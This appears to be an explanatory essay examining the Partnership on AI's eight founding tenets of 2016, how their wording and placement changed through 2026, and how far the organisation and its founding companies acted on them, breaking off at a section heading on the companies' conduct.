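# The Partnership on AI's founding tenets of 2016: their wording, its changes, and the members' conduct

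## What the eight tenets said in 2016

The Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society is a non-profit organisation in which technology companies, universities, charities and other groups work out good practice for artificial intelligence. Amazon, Google, DeepMind, Facebook (now Meta), IBM and Microsoft announced it in New York on 28 September 2016. The press usually counted five founders, because Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. The announcement came with a website that listed eight "tenets", short statements of what the new body believed and meant to do. Judging whether anyone later kept them starts with the wording, most of which required little that an outsider could check.

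### The launch and its motives

Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, served as interim co-chairs. According to the launch website, Partnership on AI (2016), the idea grew out of informal talks among the companies' scientists earlier that year. Parloff (2016) reported in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the board was to have ten members, one from each of the five companies and five from universities and non-profits.

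In public the founders talked mostly about trust. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, argued that the benefits of AI would depend on public engagement and ethical discussion as much as on good algorithms. Statt reported in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that Horvitz and his colleagues had acted partly because of what Horvitz described to reporters as an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI. Horvitz and Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford, had analysed thirty years of New York Times articles about AI, a study that Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* described at the launch. They found that coverage had grown sharply since 2009 and had stayed more hopeful than fearful, but that worries about ethics, lost jobs and loss of control over AI had all increased. Horvitz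 also thought that research into the social effects of AI had fallen behind the technology, and gave the example of systems that pick up hidden biases from their training data.

Fear of regulation seems to have played a part too. Stanford University's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, a repost of a New York Times story from 1 September 2016, relied partly on unnamed people who were helping to set up the group. The newspaper reported that the industry worried regulators would write rules for AI, so the companies wanted a framework for a "self-policing organization". Their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and non-governmental organisations work together on free expression and privacy. By launch day, however, the co-chairs were telling journalists that the Partnership would not punish a member that violated its ethics, according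 to Quartz. The evidence that fear of regulation was a motive is weaker than the evidence for worry about public opinion, because it comes from unnamed sources and reporters' interpretation. Horvitz told Xconomy that the Partnership's research might help regulators find where rules made sense.

Apple was not named as a member when the tenets were published, and BetaNews noted its absence in the headline of *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*. Apple joined on 27 January 2017, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*, and the Partnership still gave it the title of founding member. An Apple spokesperson told TechNewsWorld, for *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*, that the company had contributed to the tenets before the launch but could not complete its membership in time.

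The competing companies went back and forth over the draft. Horvitz told Xconomy that he felt free to decide on Microsoft's behalf, but that he sensed "some legal review going on about the implications of the words for business" at other companies. He did not think anyone had compromised in the end. The verbs in the finished list are at least consistent with close review by lawyers.

### The list, tenet by tenet

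BetaNews printed the whole list at the launch. Tenet six gives a general aim, to maximise the benefits of AI and address its challenges, and five ways of pursuing it, so the list makes twelve separate statements in all. Their verbs express three kinds of commitment. A belief ("we believe") commits the speaker only to holding an opinion, an effort ("we will seek", "we strive") to trying, and an undertaking to doing something or bringing it about.

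| Tenet | Content | Key words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI should benefit and empower as many people as possible | "We will seek to ensure" | Effort |
| 2 | Teach and listen to the public; ask interested groups for feedback, keep them informed, answer their questions | "We will educate and listen" | Undertaking |
| 3 | Open research and discussion on the ethical, social, economic and legal implications of AI | "We are committed to" | Undertaking |
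| 4 | AI research and development should involve, and answer to, a broad range of interested groups | "We believe" | Belief |
| 5 | Bring in business representatives, so that the Partnership understands the concerns of particular fields | "We will engage with and have representation from" | Undertaking |
| 6, first item | Protect people's privacy and security | "Working to protect" | Effort |
| 6, second item | Understand and respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect | "Striving to" | Effort |
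| 6, third item | Keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to their influence on society | "Working to ensure" | Effort |
| 6, fourth item | AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy, and operates within secure limits | "Ensuring" | Undertaking |
| 6, fifth item | Oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights; promote safeguards | "Opposing" | Undertaking |
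| 7 | People should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate | "We believe that it is important" | Belief |
| 8 | A culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | "We strive to create" | Effort |

The "we" in the tenets could mean the organisation or its member companies. The line above the list on the Partnership on AI website, which the Partnership later reworded, read "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets". This suggests the organisation. Tenets two and five fit this reading, since only the organisation had a programme to seek feedback on and seats to fill. The items on privacy and reliability make more sense as promises by the companies, which built the products. A critic who accuses a company of breaking a tenet therefore has to show first that the tenet applied to companies.

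No outsider could show that a company had breached tenet one, because it sets no minimum number of beneficiaries and a company whose products help only a few can always reply that it sought to help more. Tenet two is a little easier to check, since an outsider would notice if the Partnership held no public events and answered no letters, but anything above complete neglect would arguably satisfy it.

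Tenet three, the open research tenet, covers research on the implications of AI but not research on AI itself, so a company could keep its models, data and code secret without breaking it. A company that stopped its own scientists from publishing on the social harms of its products would break it, on any fair reading, but outsiders would probably need a leak to find out. The founders were more definite in the press release, which TelecomTV reprinted as *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). They said that members would publish research "under an open license", which outsiders can check by looking up the licence.

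In tenet four, the founders used the strong word "accountable" but did not say to whom developers should answer, or how. A company that answers to no outsiders can still sincerely believe that it should. Critics could call that hypocrisy, but it would not contradict the tenet.

Tenet five, which promises representation to business, is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a list of members. On a loose reading, the founders had already kept it when they announced it, since their own companies held half of the board. But the phrase "domain-specific concerns" suggests that they meant the industries that use AI, and elsewhere on the website they named health care, finance, transport, manufacturing and several others. On either reading, it is odd that business is the only group to which the tenets promise representation. The matching promise to outsiders, that the board would have equal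 numbers of corporate and non-corporate members, appeared only in the press release and the website's question-and-answer section.

The first three items under tenet six are hard to check because they promise effort, while outsiders see only results. If a company leaks the records of a million customers, the leak does not prove that the company had not been "working to protect" them. The fourth item, "ensuring" that AI is reliable, promises a result without qualification, so any serious malfunction would break it. WRVO's launch report, *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), recalled a Microsoft chatbot that had learned from its conversations on Twitter and turned offensive. Another such episode after the launch would have put Microsoft in breach. No developer could meet that standard, so the promise does not help anyone tell a careless company from a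 careful one.

The last item, the human rights clause, concerns AI that would "violate international conventions or human rights". It ends with a commitment to technologies that "do no harm", which Xconomy thought echoed Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics and the Hippocratic Oath. Statt misquoted the first phrase as "international conventions on human rights", which would limit the clause to human rights treaties. The actual wording also covers treaties on other subjects, such as the laws of war, and rights that no treaty mentions.

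Suppose a founding company sells face recognition to a police force, which uses it to track peaceful protesters. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that the tracking violates a right, which a court may need years to settle. The critic would also have to show that the company could foresee the violation, because the clause is about AI that "would" violate rights. The hardest step is to show that the company did not oppose it. The founders never explained what opposing involves, and it might mean refusing the sale or just adding a sentence to the terms of service. It is even less clear whether other members have failed to oppose the sale if they say nothing about it. Statt thought that the clause appeared to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but could not see how the coalition would keep its members away from defence contracts or police technology. A breach would be clear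 only in an extreme case, such as a company knowingly building a weapon that a treaty bans. Even so, of the twelve statements this one comes closest to limiting what a company may sell.

Tenet seven, on interpretability, is weaker than it looks. The founders wrote that people should be able to understand and interpret the operation of AI systems, but added "for purposes of explaining the technology". They didn't mention other purposes, such as helping a patient contest a decision, an auditor look for discrimination, or an engineer find a dangerous fault before release. Horvitz imagined a doctor asking an AI assistant why it rated one patient as more likely than others to catch an infection in hospital. A company could explain the technology by publishing a clear general account of how its system ranks patients, without telling the doctor why it gave this patient that rating. But the wording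 also allows a more generous reading, in which explaining a technology includes explaining its outputs.

Under either reading, a company that releases a completely opaque system has not broken the tenet, because it may still believe that interpretability is important but have decided that accuracy or speed was more important this time. Only an open statement that interpretability does not matter would contradict the text. There was a decent reason for this caution. Horvitz told Xconomy that the ability to explain what AI systems infer was "way behind" their ability to infer it, so the companies would not have known how to keep a firm promise of interpretable systems.

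In tenet eight, the members again commit to an effort, this time to create a culture of openness among scientists and engineers. The tenet doesn't mention the public, and no outsider could say at what point such a culture falls short.

### What the list left out

The founders set no deadlines or measures of success, did not require members to report on what they had done, and attached no penalty to a breach. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, saw the same gap across the field, which by then had at least 84 sets of such principles. He compared AI development with medicine, where doctors have legal duties to their patients, proven ways of turning principles into practice, and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers had no equivalent, so the tenets' "do no harm" clause, which borrows from the Hippocratic Oath, was a weaker commitment from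 them than from doctors. Ten years after the launch, the Partnership wrote in *Progress Through Partnership* that responsible AI needs both commitments and "evidence that they're being kept", and announced a public tracker to collect that evidence.

The tenets also do not mention lobbying. In a press release reprinted by TelecomTV, the founders said that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This statement of intention covered only the organisation, and the companies kept their own lobbyists. A founder could therefore campaign against an AI law without contradicting that statement or any express term of the tenets.

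The tenets also contain no reference to advanced AI escaping human control. The word "safety" is absent too, although it appears elsewhere on the launch website. The nearest thing is the phrase "operates within secure constraints" in tenet six, which a reader could stretch to cover the problem but sounds more like ordinary security engineering. The founders almost certainly knew about the worry. Horvitz had counted mentions of it in newspaper articles, and around 2009 he had organised a study in which AI researchers assessed how likely "super-intelligence" was. The founders seem to have preferred nearer problems. IBM's Guruduth Banavar described the group's goals to WRVO as near-term, and the president of the main scientific society for AI hoped the group would stay away from distant doomsday scenarios.

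Most other lists of the period had the same gap. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018), in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, searched 27 sets of principles, including the tenets, for ten topics and found that most did not cover human-level or superhuman AI. One exception was the Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, only months after the Partnership's launch, and which urged caution about AI systems that improve themselves. By April 2018, the Partnership had moved some way in that direction. The goals its executive director presented to Congress that month, in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, included the "containment" and "safety" of AI, though the tenets in the testimony's appendix still mentioned neither.

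## How the wording and its place on the website changed

For years after the launch, the Partnership left the eight tenets almost unchanged. It rewrote the line that introduces them, which matters because that line shows whose promises they are. In 2025 it published a list of the tenets without the human rights clause, and at about the same time it removed the tenets from its website's menu.

### The dated copies

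Journalists made the earliest copies of the tenets. The full list appears in BetaNews and in Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership to make AI*, which also gives the launch date. Shortlist's *Google, Facebook and fellow tech giants unite to decide Artificial Intelligence ethics* has parts of it. The BetaNews and Shortlist articles both mention Apple's absence, so they were written before Apple joined in January 2017. The Institute for Exponential Growth's *Partnership on AI*, a blog post of April 2017, reproduces much of the Partnership's website, including the tenets.

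The latest complete copy of the tenets is on the Partnership's former website, which it keeps online at a separate address. The page, *Tenets*, has no date. The best clue to its date is in the site's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which lists Rebecca Finlay as acting executive director. Finlay signed a letter with that title on 10 February 2021, in the Partnership's annual report for 2020, and became chief executive later that year, so the answer about her dates from 2021.

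The answer about the leadership gives only a latest date for the tenets page, which could have reached its final form years before 2021. Somebody evidently updated that answer without updating another in the same list, which puts the membership at "50+" organisations, although the Partnership had counted more than a hundred by January 2020. Even the latest date assumes that the Partnership stopped editing the old site once it had a new one.

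The tenets differ in one word across all these copies. At the launch the founders committed themselves to open research and "dialog". The blog copy of April 2017 has the same spelling, but the old site has "dialogue". The spelling probably changed before the end of January 2020, when the Partnership used "dialogue" in paraphrasing the open research tenet in its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020). The other differences look like copying slips. Quartz left out a comma in the item about socially responsible engineers, and the blog has the list under the heading "tennets".

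The Partnership kept revising the text around the tenets, but not the tenets themselves. By April 2017, its website already listed the goals mentioning "containment" and "safety" that its executive director presented to Congress in 2018. Its vision also changed. In 2020 it hoped that AI would empower humanity by contributing to a fairer world, and it now hopes that "humanity develops AI" to that end, so the subject is now humanity rather than AI.

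### A misquotation in The Verge

On launch day, Statt quoted the human rights clause in The Verge as opposing AI that would violate "international conventions on human rights". The old site has "or" instead of "on". A reader who compared only these two texts would conclude that the Partnership had made an important change after the launch by widening the clause beyond human rights treaties.

The Partnership almost certainly did not change "on" to "or". BetaNews, Quartz and Shortlist all have "or", as does Xconomy's quotation of 29 September. If "on" was the original wording, the Partnership must have corrected its website almost at once, and all four outlets must have copied the corrected version. That is possible, but other quotations in Statt's article are also inexact. Statt calls tenet three the second, turns "cooperation, trust, and openness" into "cooperation, openness, and trust",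 and writes "dialogue" where the other launch copies have "dialog". A writer or editor working quickly would explain all four differences.

Two days after the launch, the security company Sophos repeated the wrong version in *Facebook, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM team up on AI* (2016). Sophos took the quotation from The Verge, which it credited, so its article adds no support for "on".

### Whose promises they are

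The main change was to the line introducing the list. At the launch, and still in the blog copy of April 2017, it read "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets". On the old site it reads "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets". The Partnership made the change between April 2017 and about 2021. Dated copies of the tenets page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine could narrow that interval.

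The new line can be read as stricter, because to "share" a tenet, the word used in the old line, is only to hold it in common with others. "Our members" also makes clear that the tenets cover the companies, so a critic of Amazon no longer has to show that they do.

The verb "endeavor," however, weakens even the firmest tenets, because members now commit only to trying to uphold them. The item about "ensuring" that AI is reliable was once a commitment to a result. Under the new line, a company whose system fails badly can answer that it tried. A company that sold face recognition to an abusive police force could say much the same about the human rights clause, if it could point to some effort to prevent the abuse.

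On balance, the new line probably helps critics. Seven of the twelve statements already promised only a belief or an effort, so the weaker verb weakens only the other five, while naming the members adds something that was missing from nearly all twelve. The line fits tenets two and five badly, though, because only the organisation can keep them. "Our members" also covers many organisations that build no AI. By 2020 these included UNICEF and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the line applies to them in the same way as it does to Google.

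The Partnership on AI changed how it introduced the tenets again in *Principles to Practice* (2025), its annual report for 2024, writing that with the help of its community "we are able to uphold the tenets that guide us". In this wording, the Partnership upholds the tenets with the Partners' help, and the members are no longer named as responsible. The Partnership also dropped the cautious "endeavor" and took it for granted that it lives up to the tenets, although the report does not go through them and show how.

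| Copy | Date | Introductory line | Tenet three | Items under tenet six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch website and press copies | September 2016 | "The Partnership on AI shares the following tenets" | "dialog" | All five |
| Institute for Exponential Growth | April 2017 | The same | "dialog" | All five |
| Tenets page on the old site | By about 2021 | "Our members believe in and endeavor to uphold the following tenets" | "dialogue" | All five |
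| Annual report for 2024 | 2025 | "we are able to uphold the tenets that guide us" | "dialogue" | None |

### The shortened tenet six

The report for 2024 still lists eight tenets, but the sixth gives only its general aim of maximising the benefits of AI and addressing its challenges. It omits the five items that used to follow, including the promises about privacy and reliability and the human rights clause. The web version, the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2024*, has the same list.

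The cut may have an innocent explanation. In the printed report the tenets sit beside figures on the make-up of the staff, and a designer short of room would naturally shorten the longest entry. The web page had plenty of room, but whoever built it probably copied the printed text. The cut was still deliberate, because the sentence continues with "by" and a colon in the full version, and somebody replaced both with a full stop.

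It seems more likely that an editor shortened the list than that the Partnership decided to abandon the five items. The report mentions no change to the tenets, and the Partnership's website still had a separate entry for them in 2025. But the report prints the shortened list under the heading "PAI's Tenets" and doesn't indicate that anything is missing, so someone reading the tenets there for the first time would not know that the Partnership had ever opposed AI that violates human rights.

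The shortened list keeps three of the original's five firm commitments: to educate and listen to the public, to support open research and discussion, and to give business a voice. None of the three concerns how an AI product behaves or who may buy it. On those subjects, the list contains only statements of what the members believe or will try to do.

### From a page of their own to a passing mention

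On the old site, the tenets had their own page, which the Partnership linked to from its annual report for 2019. A visitor could still miss them, because they were not in the site's main introduction, *About Us*, which consisted of goals, areas of work, endorsements from well-known researchers and answers to common questions.

Even when the Partnership invoked the tenets, it was vague about their content. In the report for 2019, it described a culture of "diversity and belonging" as "embedded in our tenets", then called the tenets "values". None of the eight mentions diversity or belonging. The closest is the fourth, under which AI developers should be accountable to a broad range of interested groups.

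A separate values statement followed within a year. Finlay's letter of February 2021 presents it, together with a new vision and mission, as something the Partnership had "solidified in 2020" with the help of its Partners. The statement has five headings, each with a sentence or two of explanation:

- Equity & Inclusion
- Conviction & Dependability
- Learning & Compassion
- Transparency & Accountability
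- Diligence & Excellence

The values repeat parts of the tenets. Under the fourth heading, the Partnership aims for "a culture of cooperation, trust, and accountability", a phrase from tenet eight with "accountability" replacing "openness". It also wants everyone to be able to understand how AI systems work, which goes further than the interpretability tenet in one respect because it omits the qualification about "explaining the technology". The tenets' commitments on privacy, reliable systems and human rights have no counterpart in the values. Several of the tenets concerned what companies build and sell, but the five values mostly describe how the Partnership itself should behave, so a company could follow all of them in meetings without limiting what it sells.

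The report for 2020 presents the values statement where it might have presented the tenets, although the statement did not formally replace them. The report devotes a page to the values, then illustrates each one with a project, and never uses the word "tenets". The word is also absent from the Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021), the annual report for 2021, and from the Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024), which covers 2023. The opening letter of the report for 2021 is dated 10 February 2021, but the report describes events of the following November and December. Finlay's letter in the previous report has the same date, so somebody probably reused the old page without changing the date.

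The tenets returned in the report for 2024, but the Partnership on AI was removing them from its website's menu. Two copies of its blog listings with a 2025 copyright line have "Tenets" in the "About Us" menu, below "Mission, Vision, & Values" and "Pillars". A copy of the page announcing the report for 2023, with the same copyright year, has "Pillars" in the menu but not "Tenets". A copy of the page for *PAI’s 2022 Annual Report* (2023) with a 2026 copyright line has neither entry.

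It is fairly safe to infer that the menu with the tenets is the older of the two from 2025. It includes "AI & Media Integrity", the programme that led to "AI & Human Connection". The latter appears in the menu without the tenets, and the Partnership's report for 2025 described it as the newest area of work. So the Partnership seems to have removed the tenets from the menu during 2025, the year in which it printed the shortened list. This depends on the copyright line being up to date. The newest articles in the blog listings date from March 2023, but they don't help date the menus because the listings come from deep in the archive and link to newer posts. The tenets page may also have stayed online after its menu entry was removed.

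The Partnership on AI's current introduction to itself, *About Us*, does not mention the tenets. The text dates from 2024 or later, because it refers to a steering committee on philanthropy that the Partnership launched that year. It lists four values: justice, trust, respect and compassion. Only "compassion" remains from the ten nouns in the 2020 headings, which also included "transparency" and "accountability". Critics could at least argue about what verbs in the tenets, such as "ensuring" or "opposing", required, whereas "respect" on its own does not specify who should respect whom or what would count as a failure.

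The Partnership on AI also left the tenets out of its tenth-anniversary timeline, which is on the same page where it announced its plan to track commitments. The entries for 2016 cover the founding and the press's response to it. Principles first appear under 2017, when a meeting of all the Partners in Berlin "establishes PAI's core values". That seems to conflict with Finlay's account, in which the values date from 2020, unless the Partners began work on them in Berlin and finished three years later. The timeline is unreliable on other dates too. It puts the Partnership's first policy forum in New York in 2023, but according to the report for 2023 that meeting was part of a British event, and the report for 2024 places the New York forum a year later. The omission of the tenets therefore shows how little they mattered to whoever compiled the timeline, but it is weak evidence that anyone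 had decided to disown them.

The Partnership on AI mentioned the tenets again in March 2026, in its annual report for 2025. The report repeats the sentence about upholding "the tenets that guide us", this time without a list. The passage opens with a sentence slightly altered from tenet one. The founders had sought to ensure that AI technologies "benefit and empower" as many people as possible, while the report refers to technologies that "are built to benefit and empower" them. The added words shift the aim from what AI does for people towards what its makers intend.

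The web version of the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* keeps the borrowed sentence but drops the mention of the tenets. The Partnership writes there only that its community helps it to "advance positive outcomes for people and society". The PDF repeats the previous year's sentence word for word, so somebody most likely cut the mention while preparing or revising the web page.

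## What the Partnership did to uphold the tenets

The Partnership had almost no means of upholding the tenets except persuasion. It produced guidance on several of the subjects the tenets cover, and some founding companies used parts of that guidance. Its published rules contain no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks a tenet.

### Powers and money

On launch day, the co-chairs ruled out punishing members. According to Statt, Suleyman told reporters that day that they were there "to learn from one another" and to be open about the work they were struggling with. The founders hoped the rest of the industry would follow their example.

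According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, its bylaws require as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies. Six non-corporate directors joined the six company directors in 2017, with Google and DeepMind sharing a seat. The non-corporate directors included Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's top economic adviser, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, according to International Business Times UK. About five years after the founding, the Partnership announced in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* that the board would grow to 18 and that companies other than the founders could hold seats.

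The board has equal numbers of corporate and non-profit directors, which favours the companies because only 17 of the 98 Partners in the Partnership on AI's report for 2020 came from industry. If the board decides by simple majority, the non-profit directors cannot discipline a company without at least one corporate vote. But directors have no say over the findings of individual projects, a rule meant to stop the founding companies from suppressing research that might cost them money.

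Companies supplied 53% of the Partnership on AI's revenue, according to its report for 2025, and philanthropy supplied the rest. Each company contributes yearly once the board has accepted it as a member. The money goes to general running costs, so a company cannot pay for a study it likes or cut off one it dislikes. But it can leave and stop contributing. This gives the Partnership a reason to be tactful, though it does not prove that any company has threatened to leave.

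The board must approve every application to join, but the Partnership publishes no rule for removing members. Its governance page does not explain how to complain about a member, who would investigate, or whether the board could expel one. Neither does the earlier version of the page on its old site, or its former list of frequently asked questions. The full bylaws may contain a removal clause, since the governance page only summarises them, but the published rules do not state that breaking a tenet could lead to removal.

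### Work on the tenets' subjects

The Partnership came closest to acting on the human rights clause in its work on American criminal justice. In 2019 it published a report on risk assessment tools, which use a person's record to estimate how likely they are to be arrested again or miss a court date. In October 2020, VentureBeat (2020) described the Partnership as opposed to using such algorithms before trial.

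The Partnership was blunter about PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether federal prisoners will be rearrested. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Attorney General William Barr listed six factors for deciding which prisoners should have priority for transfer to home confinement. One was the PATTERN score, and Barr wrote that anyone who scored above "minimum" risk should not have priority. The Partnership argued in an April brief that officials should not use the tool for this purpose. An earlier version of PATTERN had rated 30% of white men as minimum risk but only 7% of African American men, and the Partnership traced the problem to racial bias in the data. It also pointed out that the tool predicts arrests rather than crimes, and was never designed to predict how someone would behave in home confinement during a pandemic.

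The Partnership took no such position on face recognition. In 2020 it published an educational guide to the technology but did not say whether anyone should use it. Amazon and Microsoft sold face recognition, whereas none of the Partnership's major companies sold risk assessment tools for use before trial, as Rodrigo Ochigame noted in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that the organization decided case by case where it could have the most impact.

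Besides commercial pressure, disagreement among members could also explain why the Partnership didn't take a side on face recognition bans. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation were all members and had led or supported such bans, so the Partnership would have opposed some of its members whichever side it took. But an organisation that waits for agreement will rarely oppose a product that its members sell, and the human rights clause matters most for those products.

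ABOUT ML, a project to standardise how developers document machine-learning systems, relates to the interpretability tenet. An outsider can learn from good documentation what data went into a system and how its makers tested it, but not why it produced a particular result. The Partnership reported that the National Security Council had recommended ABOUT ML to Congress as a model for government agencies, but its link leads to a different body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to give advice. In 2022 the Partnership ran three pilots of ABOUT ML with the United Nations' humanitarian office and the software companies Intuit and Biologit, none of which had founded the Partnership.

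The Partnership also studied how organisations used tools for explaining AI decisions. The founders had written in 2016 that people should be able to understand AI systems, but in interviews in 2019 the Partnership's researchers found that most of these tools helped engineers debug their own models and did little for the people the models affected. The Partnership then held a workshop in February 2020 on how explanations could reach a wider audience.

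The Partnership opened the AI Incident Database to the public in November 2020. The database addresses the promise of reliable AI in tenet six and holds more than a thousand reports of AI failures that caused harm or nearly did. One entry concerns a social media user whose "good morning" was automatically translated as "attack them", reportedly leading to an arrest. A product manager can search the database before launching a similar service, much as aviation authorities learn from records of past accidents. Members of the public can submit reports, so the database does not depend on the cooperation of the company responsible, but an entry has no consequences for that company beyond publicity.

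In 2023 the Partnership published a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. This went further than most of its guidance, because 18 supporting organisations wrote case studies about how they had applied it. Readers could compare what a company had endorsed with what it reported doing, but each company was describing its own conduct.

In a more recent project, the Partnership did the assessing itself. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes how Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see how well 13 providers of foundation models documented the effects of their models after release. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The two reviewers looked for practices such as sharing usage information and reporting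 incidents. A company could do well on these measures and still sell its model for a purpose that conflicts with the human rights clause.

### Adoption by the founding companies

Most of what is known about adoption comes from the Partnership on AI, which included several examples in its tenth-anniversary timeline. Lyons gave VentureBeat two more.

| Step | Founding company | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
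| Joined the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots faked video | Facebook, Microsoft | Lyons, in VentureBeat |
| Adopted recommendations on the treatment of workers who clean and label training data, 2022 | DeepMind | Partnership on AI |
| Cited guidance on publishing AI research when releasing the language model OPT-175B, 2022 | Meta | Partnership on AI |
| Reported on its use of the synthetic media framework, 2024 | Meta, Microsoft | The companies, through the Partnership on AI |
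| Submitted a case study in the framework's final round | Google | The company, through the Partnership on AI |

DeepMind's step is the best evidence of influence because it concerns how the company treats people, rather than what it writes or which contests it enters. Meta's citation shows somebody there knew the guidance, but the company might have released the model in the same way without it. Neither the timeline nor Lyons's interview mentions a change at Amazon, Apple or IBM. In the Partnership's report for 2020, Lartease Tiffith, an Amazon policy manager, praised it as "a convener" of debates but did not mention anything Amazon had done differently as a result.

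Lyons said the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency had also influenced companies, but declined to name them. Confidentiality may help a company admit a problem in front of its competitors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Lyons's claim.

### The critics and the members who stayed

Ochigame saw the criminal justice work as a graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, a member organisation. In the article for The Intercept, Ochigame argued that technology companies promoted "ethical AI" to avoid legal limits on what they could sell. Companies could accept voluntary principles, and even mild laws requiring technical adjustments, as long as governments did not ban their products. On this view, the universities and charities in the Partnership made the companies' preference look like a consensus.

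The main example was a California bill that abolished cash bail but expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to jail before trial. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the state's Judicial Council. The draft listed "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", such as checks for bias in the data. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of the scores. One of them wrote that the draft legitimized the tools by treating the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. The four urged Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to withdraw the lab from the Partnership. Ito kept the lab in the Partnership but privately told an investor that "they water down stuff we try to say".

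Ochigame quotes emails from the time, so the account is good evidence that members found the draft weak. It is less convincing about the companies' motives. They had no sales of bail software to protect, and the staff responded to the criticism by noting in the final version that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame called this a "meek concession" and thought it came easily because the companies had so little at stake. But the weak draft may equally have been an attempt to find wording that a divided membership could accept.

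The episode also fits poorly with the founders' statement that the Partnership did not intend to lobby. Its staff told members that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame conceded that this might not legally count as lobbying, and Lyons had told Congress months earlier that the Partnership meant to be a resource for policymakers. Even so, advising officials on a particular bill is close to what most readers of the founders' statement would have understood as lobbying.

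When Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, joined the Partnership, it wrote that ethical principles were only a first step and that it wanted to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms". It resigned about a year later, on 13 October 2020. Its resignation letter said that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or that the Partnership had encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" in the organisation. The Partnership's publications were of little use to Access Now because it wanted bans on technologies such as face recognition, and the members disagreed too much to support such bans.

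Access Now could judge whether companies consulted groups like itself, but it was less able to judge what happened inside them, and a year is a short time in which to see a large company change. Lyons similarly told VentureBeat that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years and that changing an industry took time. She expected some of its work with companies to produce results over the following year. The steps DeepMind and Meta took in 2022 give her some support, although neither concerned the surveillance technology that Access Now most wanted to stop.

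Many other critics of the industry stayed. The report for 2025 lists the ACLU, the AI Now Institute, the MIT Media Lab and Article 19, which campaigns for free expression, as Partners. It does not list Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation or Human Rights Watch, which were all members in 2020. The Partnership gives no reasons for their absence, so it would be unfair to count them as further resignations in protest. Staying is not an endorsement either, since a campaign group may value the chance to question engineers from Google and Microsoft even if it thinks the Partnership changes little.

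The Partnership argues that norms spread through use. Its *How We Work* describes a process in which Partners agree on a problem, write recommendations and test them in pilots. Participating organisations review their current practices, choose systems to improve and report on the results, which the Partnership turns into templates for others. The Partnership also credits conversations at its 2019 meeting with inspiring the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a technical standard for recording where images and video come from. Such cooperation can work when every company gains from a common standard, as with a label that has to be readable on many platforms, but it is much less likely to work when following the norm means giving up a profitable customer that a competitor would serve.

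### The plan for a public record

*How We Work* also promised regular public reports on changes in what Partners do. The Partnership announced a larger effort on 6 July 2026, during a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said in the announcement that the field "does not lack principles" but does lack proof (Partnership on AI, 2026). Organisations will record their actions, progress and results in a Global AI Progress Hub, and an annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess whether those actions have worked.

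Neither the Hub nor the annual report had appeared by the beginning of December 2026. The Partnership plans to open the Hub to the public in spring 2027, though BBC StoryWorks and the think tank New America have already contributed to it. In late November, the newest posts on the Partnership on AI website dated from 8 October, and none announced the annual report's publication.

The Partnership calls the report independent. A working group of Partners and outsiders will guide its method, while Partners help pay for the two initiatives. The findings could still be honest, especially if the outsiders can publish results that embarrass a funder, but the Partnership has not explained what would happen in a dispute.

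The July announcement, like the anniversary page, does not mention the tenets. The Partnership is instead organising the Hub around its strategic plan for 2027 to 2031, which concentrates on trust, human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. The Hub will also track commitments from international summits, which may include promises by the founding companies. But organisations will mostly choose what to submit, and the annual report will evaluate the actions that the Hub records. If a company leaves out a surveillance contract, the report would have to go beyond the Hub's records to examine it.

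## What the founding companies did

Google came closest to a clear breach of the tenets in 2020, when its managers pressed some researchers to soften papers about the harms of AI. Facebook's handling of face recognition also conflicted with the tenets, if American regulators described it correctly. Other well-known accusations are harder to prove, often because the companies acted under contracts that outsiders cannot read. Some founding companies gave up business in ways that fit the human rights clause.

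### Patient records and Facebook users

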